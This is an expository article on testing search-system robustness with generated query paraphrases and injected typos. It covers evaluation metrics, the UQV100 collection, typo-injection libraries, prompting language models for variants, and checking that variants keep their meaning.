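# Testing search robustness with generated paraphrases and typos: methods and validity

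## Search test collections and the meaning of robustness

Search robustness testing measures whether a search system keeps returning good results when people word the same request in different ways. Someone who feels sick after taking antibiotics might type a full question, a few keywords or a misspelled "antibotics", and the useful pages are the same in all three cases. Researchers test for this by rewriting the queries of an existing benchmark, running both versions through the system, and comparing the scores. A prompted language model now usually writes the paraphrases, and a random procedure adds the typos. Almost everything else about the method comes from information retrieval, the branch of computer science that studies search, and especially from its standard tool, the test collection.

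### How a test collection works

A test collection consists of documents, queries and relevance judgments, which are recorded grades of how well a document answers an information need. The information need is what a person wants to find out, as distinct from the words they type. To test a system, an experimenter runs the queries, looks up the grades of the returned documents, and combines them into a score. The test is somewhat less realistic because no searcher takes part, but it allows a controlled comparison of two systems, as Voorhees describes in *The Philosophy of Information Retrieval Evaluation*. Anyone can repeat the experiment later at little expense.

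Grading is the main expense. For Cranfield II, a small early collection, a team checked every document by hand for every topic, according to *Generative Information Retrieval Evaluation* (Alaofi, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2024). Nobody can do that with millions of web pages, so organizers use pooling. Several systems each submit a ranking for the query, the organizers merge the top of every ranking (the first ten or hundred documents, say), and assessors grade only the documents in that pool. Under most scoring methods, any document outside the pool counts as irrelevant, which is a problem when a reworded query retrieves pages that no assessor saw. The best-known pooled collections come from TREC, the Text REtrieval Conference, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has run since the early 1990s. By convention, these collections have one query for each information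 need.

The score that robustness studies report most often is nDCG@10, short for normalized discounted cumulative gain over the first ten results. It goes back to Järvelin and Kekäläinen (2002), who argued in *Cumulated gain-based indicators of IR performance* that an evaluation should credit a system for putting the highly relevant documents first. In its usual form, each document contributes its grade divided by a discount that grows with its rank:

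$$\mathrm{DCG@}k=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{g_i}{\log_2(i+1)}$$

Here $g_i$ is the grade of the document at rank $i$. The first document's grade counts in full, the second's is multiplied by 0.63 and the third's by 0.5. Dividing the DCG by that of the best possible order gives a number from 0 to 1.

In an invented example, a person wants to know how to get a fishing license in Maryland. The collection has three documents: A, the state's licensing page (grade 2); B, a fishing guide that links to it (grade 1); and C, an advertisement for boats (grade 0). The system ranks them differently for a seed query (the original benchmark query) and a variant (another wording of the same need).

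| Query | Ranking | DCG | nDCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| best possible order | A, B, C | 2 + 0.63 + 0 = 2.63 | 1.00 |
| seed: maryland fishing license | A, C, B | 2 + 0 + 0.50 = 2.50 | 0.95 |
| variant: how do i get a fishing license in maryland | B, A, C | 1 + 1.26 + 0 = 2.26 | 0.86 |

The variant lowers the score by 0.09, so on a single query a drop of 0.1 is about what happens when the best page slips from first place to second. Published figures are averages over many queries, though, and an average drop of 0.1 could also mean that one query in ten fell from a perfect score to zero while the other nine stayed the same. *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval Pipelines with Query Variation Generators* (Penha, Câmara and Hauff, 2021) reports a drop that large on one query. When "theraderm" was changed to "thrraderm" in "what is theraderm used for", the score of a ranking model built on the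 language model BERT fell by 1.00.

### The systems under test

A lexical retriever matches words. The standard one, BM25, scores a document by the query words it contains, giving more weight to rare words and correcting for document length. A page that contains "permit" but not "license" scores zero for the query word "license", and a misspelled word will usually match nothing.

Dense retrievers match queries to documents by something close to meaning. A neural network converts each document into a vector, a long list of numbers, in advance. It then converts the query in the same way, and the system returns the documents whose vectors are nearest. This lets a search for "queasy" find a page about nausea, but any edit to the query can also shift its vector by an amount that is hard to predict.

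A re-ranker reads the query together with each candidate document and reorders the candidates. This is too slow for a whole collection, so a faster system selects the candidates first. In the experiments of *Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges* (2026), BM25 fetches 1,000 documents and the re-ranker sorts them. If the first step misses a document because of the query's wording, the re-ranker cannot recover it.

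In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model receives the retrieved documents and writes an answer from them. A query's wording can harm both the retrieval and the model's reading of the question, and a good ranking does not guarantee a good answer. *Can QPP Choose the Right Query Variant?* (2026), which generated 30 variants for each information need, found that methods good at predicting retrieval quality did not consistently pick the variants that led to better answers. nDCG therefore measures only part of a RAG system's robustness. Even the original queries in a RAG benchmark may be generated. Upadhyay et al. (2026) clustered raw search queries into synthetic sessions and had language models write 105 long narratives from them, which became the test set of TREC's 2025 RAG Track.

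### Comparing rankings of systems

People who run such tests often care less about the scores than about which system performs best. Kendall's tau measures how closely two rankings of systems agree. It is the number of pairs of systems that both rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs.

Suppose four systems, which form six pairs, rank W, X, Y, Z on the seed queries and X, W, Y, Z on the variants. Five pairs keep their order and one is reversed, so tau is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. If W instead fell from first place to last, tau would be 0, even though the other three kept their order. Tau is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones.

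A common rule of thumb from Voorhees treats two rankings as equivalent when tau is at least 0.9. Two recent studies of machine-made relevance judgments for Brazilian Portuguese, *NormasTCU* (2026) and *Jev-as-a-Judge for Brazilian Portuguese Information Retrieval* (2026), both apply it. At a tau of 0.9, 5% of the pairs disagree. That permits 91 swapped pairs with 61 systems, but a comparison of fewer than seven systems, such as one of four, can't have any. Tau also gives every swap the same weight, so swapping the top two systems lowers it no more than swapping the bottom two.

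### Why one query per need is a weak test

Using one query per information need keeps the judging affordable, and it has given researchers a stable, reusable environment, as Alaofi, Gallagher and colleagues (2023) point out in *Can Generative LLMs Create Query Variants for Test Collections?*. But the resulting score combines how well the system serves the need with how well it copes with one particular phrase. In *Demographically-Inspired Query Variants Using an LLM*, Alaofi, Ferro and colleagues (2025) give an example of how much the phrase can matter. They had the language model GPT-4 rewrite a TREC query in the style of different kinds of searcher, and scored each version with BM25 and with ANCE, a dense retriever.

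| Wording | Manner | ANCE, nDCG@10 | BM25, nDCG@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Please find solutions for dealing with nausea caused by antibiotic medication | voice search | 0.63 | 0.26 |
| Coping strategies for nausea resulting from antibiotic use | scientist | 0.51 | 0.00 |
| What to do when antibiotics make you queasy | plain paraphrase | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Treatment for nausea from antibiotics | keyword style | 0.47 | 0.15 |
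| What to do if antibiotics cause nausea | seed query | 0.35 | 0.23 |
| What should one do when antibiotics make feel sick | non-native speaker | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| How can I feel better if medicine for sickness makes me throw up? | child | 0.10 | 0.19 |

A benchmark with only the seed query would show a modest lead for ANCE. The lead is very large with the scientist's wording, but BM25 wins with the child's. This is a single information need, chosen as an illustration, so it shows that such reversals happen but not how often.

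TREC's Query Track ran in 1998 and 1999 and then lapsed. According to NIST's *Overview* of the first year, the field lacked enough queries of various types, so the track collected many formulations of past topics. In the second year, 8 systems each ran 21 natural-language queries for each of 50 topics. Liggett and Buckley (2001), in *The Effect of Query Choice on Information Retrieval*, analyzed the results and found that adding or dropping a word or two could make a large difference. *The TREC-8 Query Track* (Buckley and Walz, 1999) describes a puzzle that partly motivated the track. In a typical TREC task, the best system overall is the best one on only perhaps 5 to 10% of the topics, and averages hide this.

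Interest in the question did not revive strongly until 2015. In *User Variability and IR System Evaluation*, Bailey, Moffat and colleagues (2015) asked whether a test design that removes the differences between users also limits what the results show about real use. They collected queries from many people for the same needs and found that wording affected the scores substantially more than either the topic or the retrieval algorithm did. A companion study by Moffat, Scholer and colleagues, *Pooled Evaluation Over Query Variations*, states in its subtitle that users are as diverse as systems. The judgments in existing collections covered too few of the documents that the new queries retrieved to support much further work of this kind, so the group built a collection for the purpose.

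### UQV100

Bailey, Moffat and colleagues (2016) built that collection, UQV100, from 100 topics in TREC's 2013 and 2014 web tracks. For each topic they wrote a backstory, a short description of a situation in which a person might need the information. In the backstory for the Maryland topic, the reader has long dreamed of a fishing holiday there and may need a fishing license. It ends, "How do you get one?" The pronoun is deliberate, because spelling out the whole question would give the worker a query to copy.

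Crowd workers read a backstory, typed the first query they would send to a search engine, and estimated how many useful documents they would need. Removing careless workers left 263 people and 10,835 queries, about 108 per backstory. The builders put the queries in lower case, stripped stray spaces and final punctuation, and ran them through Bing's spelling service. This left an average of 57.7 distinct queries per backstory, with a range from 19 to 101.

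For the fishing license, there were 53 different queries. The most popular, "maryland fishing license", came from 14 people, so even that query would have represented only about one searcher in eight if a benchmark had used it alone. Simple needs also produce varied queries. *Where Do Queries Come From?* (Alaofi, Gallagher and colleagues, 2022) cites a backstory about cooking Beef Stroganoff for a dinner party, for which 108 people produced 19 wordings, even after spelling correction and the merging of word forms such as singular and plural.

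Two features of UQV100's design matter for later uses. Its builders corrected the spelling of the queries, which made sense for them because a live search engine would do the same, but the cleaned queries therefore don show how people mistype. Studying typos requires the raw queries, which the builders also released. The judging pool came from a single system, BM25, run on all the variants to a depth of ten, with a second round of judging where it seemed most needed. This pool suits comparisons between wordings, but the builders warn that it weakens comparisons between systems.

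The queries in UQV100 also come from paid workers, recruited from two English-speaking crowds, who were imagining an information need. Researchers still usually compare generated queries with UQV100, mostly because there are few alternatives.

### What robustness means

A search system is robust to a change of wording if its effectiveness drops little when the wording of a query changes but the information need stays the same. The simplest measure of this drop is the seed query's score minus the average score of its variants.

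The loss can be absolute or relative, and the two measures can rank the same changes differently. When Penha and colleagues turned "define visceral" into "what is visceral", their BERT ranker lost 0.26 points, or 38% of its score. When they scrambled "right pelvic pain causes" into "causes pelvic pain right", it lost only 0.18 points, but that was 46%. Averaging over variants also hides the differences between them. In the antibiotics example, the six rewrites give ANCE a mean of 0.39 against 0.35 for the seed, so by the simple definition it loses nothing. Yet its score on a single wording ranges from 0.10 to 0.63. The mean doesn't help a searcher who writes like the child in that table, so a careful study will also report the spread or the worst case.

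Robustness is also separate from quality. A system that returns irrelevant results for every wording of a query is perfectly robust. In *PersonalQuery-Benchmark*, Liang, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on 6,516 product-search queries, varying the sentence structure and typing errors while keeping the product the same, and found that the more effective models were not necessarily more robust. It also makes little sense to call a system robust without naming the change to the query. *Are LLM-Based Retrievers Worth Their Cost?* (2026) paraphrases queries, swaps in synonyms, inserts unrelated words, and lengthens or shortens the text, and its four models differ greatly in which of these changes they handle well.

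### Same meaning, plausible wording

This definition requires each variant to express the same information need as its seed query, a property called meaning preservation. If a variant changes the meaning, a lower score may not be the system's fault. For example, if "popular food in switzerland" becomes "popular food in zurich", the results should change, but they are still scored against the relevance judgments for the original query.

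A second condition, representativeness, applies when someone wants to draw conclusions about users. The variants should then match the queries that real users write, in kind and in frequency. A variant can keep the original meaning and still not be representative. *The "Curse of Knowledge" in LLM Query Simulation* (Ma, Wanyan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from UQV100, where the backstory concerns a friend who visited the UK during the outbreak of mad cow disease and now worries about their health. A person with that much information might type "mad cow disease symptoms in humans". A language model wrote "NHS guidance prion disease symptoms classic vs variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob". Comparing two forms of the disease arguably narrows the request slightly, but the shorter query "variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob symptoms" would express exactly the same need, since that is the name of the human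 illness. The model's query can test whether a retriever connects the technical name to the right pages, but it does not represent what the worried friend would type, because the friend would learn those terms from the search results. None of the people who wrote queries for this backstory used them.

Authentic queries written for the same backstory can also ask for different things. For one UQV100 backstory, one worker asked what types of spiders can bite you while gardening, and another typed "signs of spider bite". When Penha and colleagues labeled a sample of query pairs from UQV100, 43% of the differences they found changed the meaning, either by shifting to another aspect or by making the request broader or narrower. Limiting a test set to strict rewordings therefore leaves out much of the variation in real queries, but including the full variation adds many queries for which a lower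 score is hard to interpret. I know of no way around this, and most studies of robustness use only strict rewordings.

Researchers who validate generated queries define "realistic" in different ways. Kruff, Bernard and Schaer (2026), in *Validating Search Query Simulations*, reviewed 24 papers and sorted their checks into two families. One tests whether generated queries are hard to tell apart from real ones, and the other tests whether they lead to similar results, such as ranking a set of systems in the same order. Alaofi and colleagues' requirements for demographic variants are closer to the first family. A variant must keep the meaning of its seed, and the kind of person it supposedly comes from must be likely to write it.

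Frequency is the easiest part of representativeness to forget, because it can't be seen in any single query. Anyone might type "thrraderm", but no search engine receives only queries with typos. The average loss on a test set in which every query has a typo is therefore the loss given a typo. Estimating the loss that users experience would also require knowing how often they make such typos, and which ones.

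## How typos are injected and paraphrases are prompted

Small choices in generating query variants, such as how many letters to change or what to include in the model's prompt, strongly affect how hard the test is.

### Injecting a typo

Penha and colleagues put exactly one spelling error in each query. Their procedure comes down to four steps:

1. Split the query into words and set aside the stopwords, very common words such as "what", "is" and "of".
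2. Pick one of the remaining words at random, each with the same chance.
3. Pick a position in that word at random.
4. Change the word at that position with one of three edits.

Suppose the query is "maryland fishing license", step 2 picks "fishing" and step 3 picks the "s". The three edits then give:

| Edit | What happens to the "s" | Result |
|---|---|---|
| neighbor swap | trades places with the "h" | maryland fihsing license |
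| random substitution | becomes any other character, here "q" | maryland fiqhing license |
| keyboard substitution | becomes a nearby key, here "d" | maryland fidhing license |

The keyboard edit imitates a finger landing slightly off target, and the swap imitates two fingers striking in the wrong order. On the query "what is durable medical equipment consist of", the keyboard edit produced "xonsist" and the swap produced "mdeical". Random substitution doesn't imitate any particular kind of error. It produced "medycal", which could pass for a phonetic misspelling, but "medqcal" was just as likely.

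Under these rules, a query that consists only of stopwords, such as "how is it being you", stays unchanged. An edit also sometimes turns one real word into another, which a spell checker that looks at single words would miss. For example, "fishing" can become "dishing" because the "d" key is next to the "f" key.

### How a typo disrupts retrieval

If no page contains "fihsing", BM25 in effect searches for "maryland license", and pages about driving licenses compete with the one about fishing. If a few pages contain the same typo, BM25 gives the rare word a high weight and ranks those pages higher. A common misspelling that also appears on web pages can therefore affect the ranking quite differently from a random string like "fiqhing".

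Dense retrievers and most re-rankers process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. A common word is often a single token, but a misspelled one is split into fragments, so "fihsing" might become "fi", "hs" and "ing". Tran (2026), in *perturber*, which describes an IBM Research tool of that name for altering text, says typos can confuse a language model because those fragments rarely appear in that order in its training data. In BM25 the misspelled word drops out of the search, but in a dense retriever its fragments shift the vector for the whole query.

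Perçin, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation at the Query Level*, measured how unfamiliar altered queries are by computing their perplexity, which is higher when a language model (here GPT-2 Large) predicts a text less well. Queries with typos had higher perplexity than the originals, while queries reworded by a language model had lower perplexity.

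A spell checker in front of the retriever would correct many typos. Perçin and colleagues left it out of their systems, arguing that it adds computation and handles specialist vocabulary poorly. Their example is "agentic", which many spell checkers flag as an error. A test without a spell checker measures the retriever alone, so the performance losses it finds may not apply to a search engine that has one.

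### Which word the typo hits

Step 2 gives every content word the same chance, but the words don't matter equally. In "maryland fishing license" the typo lands on "maryland" one time in three. BM25 then searches for fishing licenses in general and may put any state's page on top. With $n$ content words, and a loss of $L_w$ when the typo falls on word $w$, the expected loss is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{w} L_w$$

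Suppose a typo in "maryland" lowers nDCG@10 by 0.60 points, one in "fishing" by 0.30 and one in "license" by 0.15. The expected loss is 0.35, but a test with one variant per query will record only one of the three losses.

Averaging over queries still leaves considerable chance variation because the test sets are small. TREC-DL-2019, one of the two that Penha and colleagues used, has 43 queries. If each had three content words, including one key name, about 14 of the 43 typos would fall in the name, with a standard deviation of about 3. One random draw could easily put 11 typos in names and another 17. Using the invented losses above, and the average of the two smaller ones for each typo outside the name, that difference alone would change the mean loss by 0.05.

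The remedy is to make several variants of each query; Perçin and colleagues made five. With five independent typos, the chance that at least one falls in the key name of a three-word query is $1-(2/3)^5$, or 87%.

Query length also matters, because one typo damages a smaller share of a long query. Penha and colleagues suspect this is why typos did less harm on their other test set, ANTIQUE, where queries average 10.5 words, compared with 5.5 in TREC-DL-2019.

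Giving each word an equal chance of a typo is a simplification. In the query "what is theraderm used for", the content words are "theraderm" and "used", so the product name receives half the typos. If each letter in those two words were equally likely to be mistyped, the product name would receive nine in thirteen.

### Libraries and settings

Few researchers write their own code for these edits. Penha and colleagues and Perçin and colleagues both used TextAttack, a Python library that contains all three, along with random insertion and deletion of letters. Another library, nlpaug, offers a similar set, but the two libraries' default settings differ enough that their "keyboard typos" are not the same test.

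By default, TextAttack alters 10% of the words and returns one variant per input, while nlpaug alters 30% of the words and 30% of the letters within each chosen word. A typical nlpaug typo in "theraderm" would change two or three of the nine letters, giving a search such as "thwraserm". nlpaug's replacements may also include digits, capitals and symbols. These defaults make a much harsher test than the single wrong letter in Penha and colleagues' experiment.

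Percentages are also an unreliable measure of damage in short text. Perçin and colleagues used TextAttack to damage 10% and 25% of the words in each query, but their two versions of the eight-word question "when does the cannes film festival take place" have one damaged word each. The 10% version ends in "take plac" and the 25% version in "takr place". (The missing letter in "plac" is a deletion, although they describe the procedure as keyboard substitution.) If the program always makes at least one typo, "maryland fishing license" receives one typo at both levels, which damages a third of its words. Stating the number of errors per query avoids this confusion.

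Neither library protects stopwords by default. The keyboard edit in nlpaug skips words of fewer than four letters, including "is" and "of", but this also excludes the "pi" in "raspberry pi" and still allows changes to "what". TextAttack has an optional rule against changing stopwords, which its documentation demonstrates on the sentence "What I cannot create, I do not understand." All ten outputs still change "What", probably because the capital letter keeps it from matching a lower-case list. Anyone who relies on this rule should lower-case the queries first and check a few results. Separate options protect the first or last letter of a word, but they are off by default, so typos like "xonsist" can occur.

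Some ready-made recipes are unsuitable for search. TextAttack includes one based on CheckList, a method for testing language models, that replaces names, places and numbers. In the documentation's example, a sentence about traveling to Japan for 500 dollars becomes one about Chile, or about 75 dollars. The change is harmless in a test of tone, because the country doesn't affect how enthusiastic the sentence sounds, but in a search query it would change the information need.

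The last setting is the random seed (unrelated to a seed query), a number that fixes a program's random choices so that others can repeat them. Tran's tool takes a seed with every call and resets the random generator each time, so the same text, edit and seed always give the same output. Publishing the damaged queries also lets others repeat the test, even after the library has changed.

### Paraphrasing before prompting

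Before researchers could ask a general language model for a paraphrase, they needed a separate tool for each kind of change. Penha and colleagues assembled ten generators, consisting of the three typo edits and seven others. The table below applies those seven to the query "what is durable medical equipment consist of".

| Generator | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RemoveStopWords | deletes the stopwords | durable medical equipment consist |
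| T5DescToTitle | T5, a language model, trained to turn the description of a search topic into its title | a shortened version of the query |
| RandomOrderSwap | swaps two words | medical is durable what equipment consist of |
| BackTranslation | translates into German and back | what is sustainable medical equipment |
| T5QQP | T5, trained on pairs of similar questions from the website Quora | what is durable medical equipment |
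| WordEmbedSynSwap | replaces a word with its nearest neighbor among learned word vectors | what is durable medicinal equipment consist of |
| WordNetSynSwap | replaces a word with its first synonym in WordNet, a lexical database | what is long lasting medical equipment consist of |

The last four are the paraphrasers, and each makes a different kind of error. Synonym replacement ignores context, so "what is dark energy" became "what is blackness energy". In a worse example from TextAttack's documentation, its WordNet tool turned a sentence about loving to go to Japan into "I'd dear to plump to Nihon but the tickets are 500 clam".

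Back-translation relies on the second language to change the wording, and Penha and colleagues chose German because its results looked better to them than those via Spanish or French. Translating back and forth can also change the meaning, as "sustainable" shows, possibly because the German word *nachhaltig* can mean both "lasting" and "sustainable".

T5QQP was trained on about 400,000 question pairs and often returned the query unchanged. T5DescToTitle, which is meant to shorten queries rather than paraphrase them, had only 1,322 training pairs. One pair matched a sentence about rap music's bad effect on young people with the title "Rap and Crime". The trained model shortened a question about bad breath to "if i had a". The team checked the output by hand and rejected more than a third of what each paraphraser produced.

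These tools make the cause of a lower score easier to identify than prompting does. A synonym tool changes only one word, so the experimenter knows which change caused the drop, whereas a language model that rewrites a query may change the vocabulary, length, grammar and punctuation all at once. But the older tools cover fewer kinds of change. RemoveStopWords and T5DescToTitle both turn questions into keywords, and none of the ten turns keywords into a question, while a prompted model can do either.

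### Writing the prompt

To generate variants, the experimenter writes a prompt that contains an instruction, a seed query or a backstory, and the number and format of variants to return. The prompt may also describe an imagined searcher. The experimenter then sets the temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are, and removes duplicates from the output.

Alaofi and colleagues used a single template for the demographic variants in the antibiotics example. They gave GPT-4 the seed query, told it to consider the intent behind the search, and described a searcher. They then asked for three web search queries with the same meaning as the seed that this searcher would be likely to write. The output was a JSON array, a list format that a program can read, with no text before or after it.

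The descriptions covered six named personas, eight broader groups such as mobile users or domain experts, and four plain text changes taken from Penha and colleagues' categories. Each description had three variants, for a total of 54 per seed query. Three more neutral variants came from the same template without a profile, as a control to test whether the profiles made variants differ more from the seed. For every profile except the non-native speaker, the variants shared significantly fewer words with the seed than the neutral ones did.

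A detailed profile can also change the content of the query. One persona, Anne, is a retired nurse who prefers voice search. For a seed query about the book *Good to Great*, the model wrote "audio explanation of Jim Collins Good to Great book" for her. The model turned her preference for speaking her queries into a request for an audio recording.

Perçin and colleagues used shorter prompts that did not describe a searcher. They gave GPT-4o a question and asked for five paraphrases of one kind: more formal, padded with redundant information, or ambiguous. For the question about the Cannes film festival, the formal version is "When is the Cannes Film Festival set to be held?" The redundant version adds remarks about filmmakers and the picturesque city, which lengthen the question from 8 words to 42, and BM25 uses every extra word as a search term.

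Their ambiguity prompt conflicts with the purpose of a robustness test. They wanted perturbations that keep the same or nearly the same meaning, yet they told the model to make the text "unclear to answer". The result is sometimes mild, as in "When might the Cannes Film Festival be held?" But another of their examples replaces "rapper" with "artist", which broadens the request, so a system that returns pages about painters has not made a mistake.

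A more recent set of prompts comes in five grades. Huot, Kaisers and Lapata (2026), in *When is Routing Meaningful?*, wrote it to test routers, programs that decide which of several language models should answer a question, but the prompts would work on search queries just as well. They asked the model Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite for ten rewrites at each level, dropped the duplicates and kept five. Their published examples include these, for "How to reduce the pain of a sore throat with a natural substance?":

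| Level | Rewrite |
|---|---|
| 1. characters | How to reduce the pain of a sore throat wth a natural subtsance |
| 2. words | Alleviate pain from a sore throat using a natural remedy |
| 3. syntax | a full question that ends "to reduce the pain of a sore?" |
| 4. paraphrase | a question about "natural remedies I can use to soothe a sore throat" |
| 5. rambling | "The sky is blue today. Question:" and then the original, unchanged |

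Huot and colleagues order the levels by increasing distance from the original meaning, but that order is doubtful for a search test. The rambling version contains the whole original query, so a lexical retriever can still match all of its words, whereas the paraphrase replaces several of them. The levels also overlap, since the word-level prompt allows misspellings as well as synonyms. The syntax example omits the word "throat", which changes the request more than anything at level 4 or 5. It would be safer to treat the levels as five kinds of change than as a scale of difficulty.

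Only Alaofi and colleagues' template mentions search. The other two sets of prompts refer to a "text" or a "prompt", and the printed rewrites are mostly complete sentences with capitals and question marks. Perçin and colleagues also had to tell the model not to answer the question, because a chat model normally tries to answer questions it receives.

### Seed query or backstory

All of these prompts start from an existing query, so the paraphrases usually stay close to one person's wording. This suits a test of strict rewordings, and most benchmarks provide only queries to start from. But a query of a few words can leave the person's meaning unclear. Given the seed "Collins The Good to Great", GPT-4 produced the paraphrase "Collins The Good to Excellent", because nothing in the seed marks "Good to Great" as a book title. A backstory about someone looking for the book would presumably have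 prevented this.

An earlier study by Alaofi and colleagues, from 2023, started from the backstories in UQV100. With no query to copy, the model must select which part of the situation to ask about, much as the crowd workers did. The resulting queries can vary more, including in the information they seek, so they are better suited to studying how people's queries vary than to strictly testing the effect of rewording. A backstory also contains more information than a searcher would type, and the model may include too much of it in the query.

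Their first attempts used a zero-shot prompt, with no example of the desired output. The model, a version of GPT-3.5, responded with long queries that read like full questions. The researchers don't explain why, but a likely reason is that the only sample of style in the prompt was the backstory, which was written in full sentences. Models of this kind are also trained to write helpful prose rather than short strings of keywords.

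A one-shot prompt fixed the problem. It described the task, stated roughly how many queries to write and how long they should be on average, and included one backstory with the queries people had written for it. The generated queries then averaged between 4.7 and 6.0 words, depending on the temperature, compared with 5.3 for the crowd workers' queries. The match is partly due to the prompt stating the target length, so it's weak evidence that the model can reproduce how people search.

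The same study compared temperatures 0 and 1 on 99 backstories. At temperature 0, the model wrote 4,803 queries, of which 24% were repeats. At temperature 1, it wrote 2,725, and only 6 queries were repeats. Temperature 0 still produced more distinct queries (3,638 against 2,719) because the model wrote so many more. But the queries from temperature 1 retrieved more distinct documents in the top ten results, 105 per backstory compared with 94, so counting distinct queries is a poor way to measure variety. In their later work with GPT-4, Alaofi and colleagues also chose temperature 1, after finding that lower settings gave much less variation and often made the model repeat phrases.

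Removing duplicates affects how well the generated queries represent real searches. In the crowd's queries for these backstories, 47% were repeats, which show which wordings are popular. A model's repeats are by-products of its settings and don't show popularity, so deleting them is reasonable. But the cleaned set then gives every wording the same weight, whether one searcher in eight would type it or one in a thousand. It may also contain near-duplicates. BM25 ignores word order, so it treats "fistula treatment" and "treatment fistula" as the same query, which is then counted twice.

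Prompted variants are also hard to reproduce. OpenAI has since withdrawn the model used in the 2023 study, so nobody can rerun the prompt on it. Alaofi and colleagues published the queries, so others can still use them.

### Typos written by a model

Tran's tool can generate typos with rules or with a language model. Its catalog of 68 perturbations includes a basic rule-based edit called "typos" and a more elaborate one called "realistic_typos", which mixes keyboard slips, common misspellings, doubled or dropped letters, phonetic errors and missing spaces. A third, "typo_paraphrase", prompts a language model to add natural human typos to the text.

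The rule-based versions take a few dozen microseconds at most, and the same seed always gives the same result. The model-written version is slower and may differ on every run, but it could add knowledge of how people misspell particular words. For example, people misspell "license" in a few common ways that a random edit will seldom produce. Tran suggests that the two kinds of typo may affect systems differently, but leaves the question open.

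Models have trouble following mechanical instructions exactly. When Alaofi and colleagues asked GPT-4 for misspelled versions of seed queries, only 80% passed an automatic check that the variant contained a misspelling and that correcting it gave a word from the seed. When they asked it to change only the word order, which a few lines of code can do perfectly, just 69% passed, because the model tended to add or drop small words.

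The number of errors is also hard to control. Huot and colleagues' character-level prompt doesn't specify a number, and their examples range from a single slip ("Wrtie a function") to a question that begins "Hoq can I get somethin gswwet". The prompt also suggests look-alike characters, as in "b3st", which people usually type on purpose.

Rule-based typos can be just as implausible, even when they are labeled realistic. With "realistic_typos", "What best describes skin?" became "Whaft best describeSS skin?" Tran picked that example because the change made a language model answer wrongly, so it may be harsher than most. Query logs are needed to check how closely any of these methods matches real misspellings. A loss "under typos" means little unless the study states the edit, the number of errors and the words it protected. Tran's main argument for a shared catalog is that two studies can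 use "typo" for different edits.

As the name "typo_paraphrase" suggests, a model may change the wording while it adds typos, and the experimenter then can't tell which change caused a drop in search performance. Paraphrasing the query first and adding typos in a separate step solves this. The order matters because a model that rewords a misspelled query will probably correct the spelling.

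## Checking that a variant keeps its meaning

Every method of generating variants sometimes changes what the query asks for, so researchers need to check the variants before using them. A person, a program or a second language model can compare each variant with its seed query. All three make mistakes often enough to affect the final scores.

### Reading the variants by hand

Penha and colleagues generated 2,430 variants, ten for each of 243 queries. A valid variant had to keep the meaning of the original query and show the kind of change its generator was built to make. The team accepted typos and reorderings automatically because fixed rules produce them. They rejected exact copies automatically and read the remaining 1,371 pairs themselves. The table gives the share of valid variants on their two test sets.

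| Change | Generator | TREC-DL-2019 | ANTIQUE |
|---|---|---|---|
| typo | neighbor swap | 100% | 99.5% |
| typo | keyboard substitution | 98% | 98.5% |
| typo | random substitution | 98% | 91% |
| word order | RandomOrderSwap | 100% | 100% |
| to keywords | RemoveStopWords | 86% | 99.5% |
| to keywords | T5DescToTitle | 81% | 68% |
| paraphrase | WordEmbedSynSwap | 63% | 62% |
| paraphrase | T5QQP | 60% | 52.5% |
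| paraphrase | BackTranslation | 53% | 46.5% |
| paraphrase | WordNetSynSwap | 37% | 35.5% |

The rates for typos are high mostly because typos were accepted without being read. If a typo turned "fishing" into "dishing", the variant would still count as valid. The four paraphrasers produced 972 variants, and only 485, about half, were valid. Besides "blackness energy" and the question cut to "if i had a", the failures include "active border" for the geological term "active margin".

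An exact copy keeps the meaning but is useless in a robustness test because the system returns the same results. The validity rates therefore count copies as failures, along with variants that change too much. Copies are the less common failure. The six generators outside the typo and word-order groups produced 1,458 variants, and the team read 1,371 of them, so at most 87 were copies. The other 479 rejections came from reading, though some of those variants may have kept the meaning but shown the wrong kind of change.

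### Two annotators who both had to agree

People accepted far more of GPT-4's variants in the 2025 study of demographic profiles. Alaofi and colleagues randomly sampled a tenth of the variants for each profile, 611 pairs in all. Each pair was judged separately by two native English speakers hired through Prolific, a website for recruiting research participants, and counted as similar only if both said it was.

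The team added one trap question for every ten pairs, in which the two queries shared words but differed in meaning. In one trap, one query was about foods to avoid with asthma and the other was about foods that help with fat loss. The team excluded from the analysis any annotator who missed a trap.

The share of similar pairs ranged from 0.67 for a general child profile to 1.00 for Antonio, one of the six named personas. It was 0.72 for domain experts, 0.97 for voice search, and only 0.76 for plain paraphrasing, the change that robustness studies use most. Paraphrasing may score lower than voice search because its profile requires the model to replace words, while a voice query can keep the important words and add "please find" in front.

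These figures are rough because each profile had only about 38 pairs. The margin of error on 0.67 is about ±0.15, so the child profile may not be worse than plain paraphrasing. Noah, the child among the named personas, scored 0.92.

The results also depend heavily on the rule that both annotators must accept a variant. The average pass rate over the sixteen profiles is about 88%, and the annotators disagreed on another 9.8% of pairs. If one "yes" had been enough, about 98% of the variants would have passed.

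Many of the disagreements came from real ambiguity. For the seed "how much money do I need in Bangkok", the model wrote "budget for a work trip to Bangkok for a reporter", a narrower request. A British annotator understood "jammed finger" differently from an American. One annotator accepted "Collins The Good to Excellent", either because they didn't recognize the book title or because they thought a searcher might misremember it.

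For the seed "how much magnolia bark to take for anxiety", the scientist persona's variant is a request for "research studies on magnolia bark extract use for anxiety mitigation". Alaofi and colleagues attribute that disagreement to scientific vocabulary, but the request has also changed from a dose to studies, and a page that gives a dose might not cite any studies.

### Word overlap

A variant should also differ visibly from its seed. Alaofi and colleagues measured this with Jaccard overlap, the number of distinct words that two queries share divided by the number of distinct words in both together:

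$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

They first put the words in lower case, removed punctuation and cut off endings, so that "antibiotic" and "antibiotics" count as the same word. The seed "What to do if antibiotics cause nausea" has seven words, and the paraphrase "What to do when antibiotics make you queasy" has eight. They share four ("what", "to", "do" and "antibiotics") of the eleven different words in the two queries combined, so the overlap is 4/11, or 0.36. The average over all profiles was 0.32.

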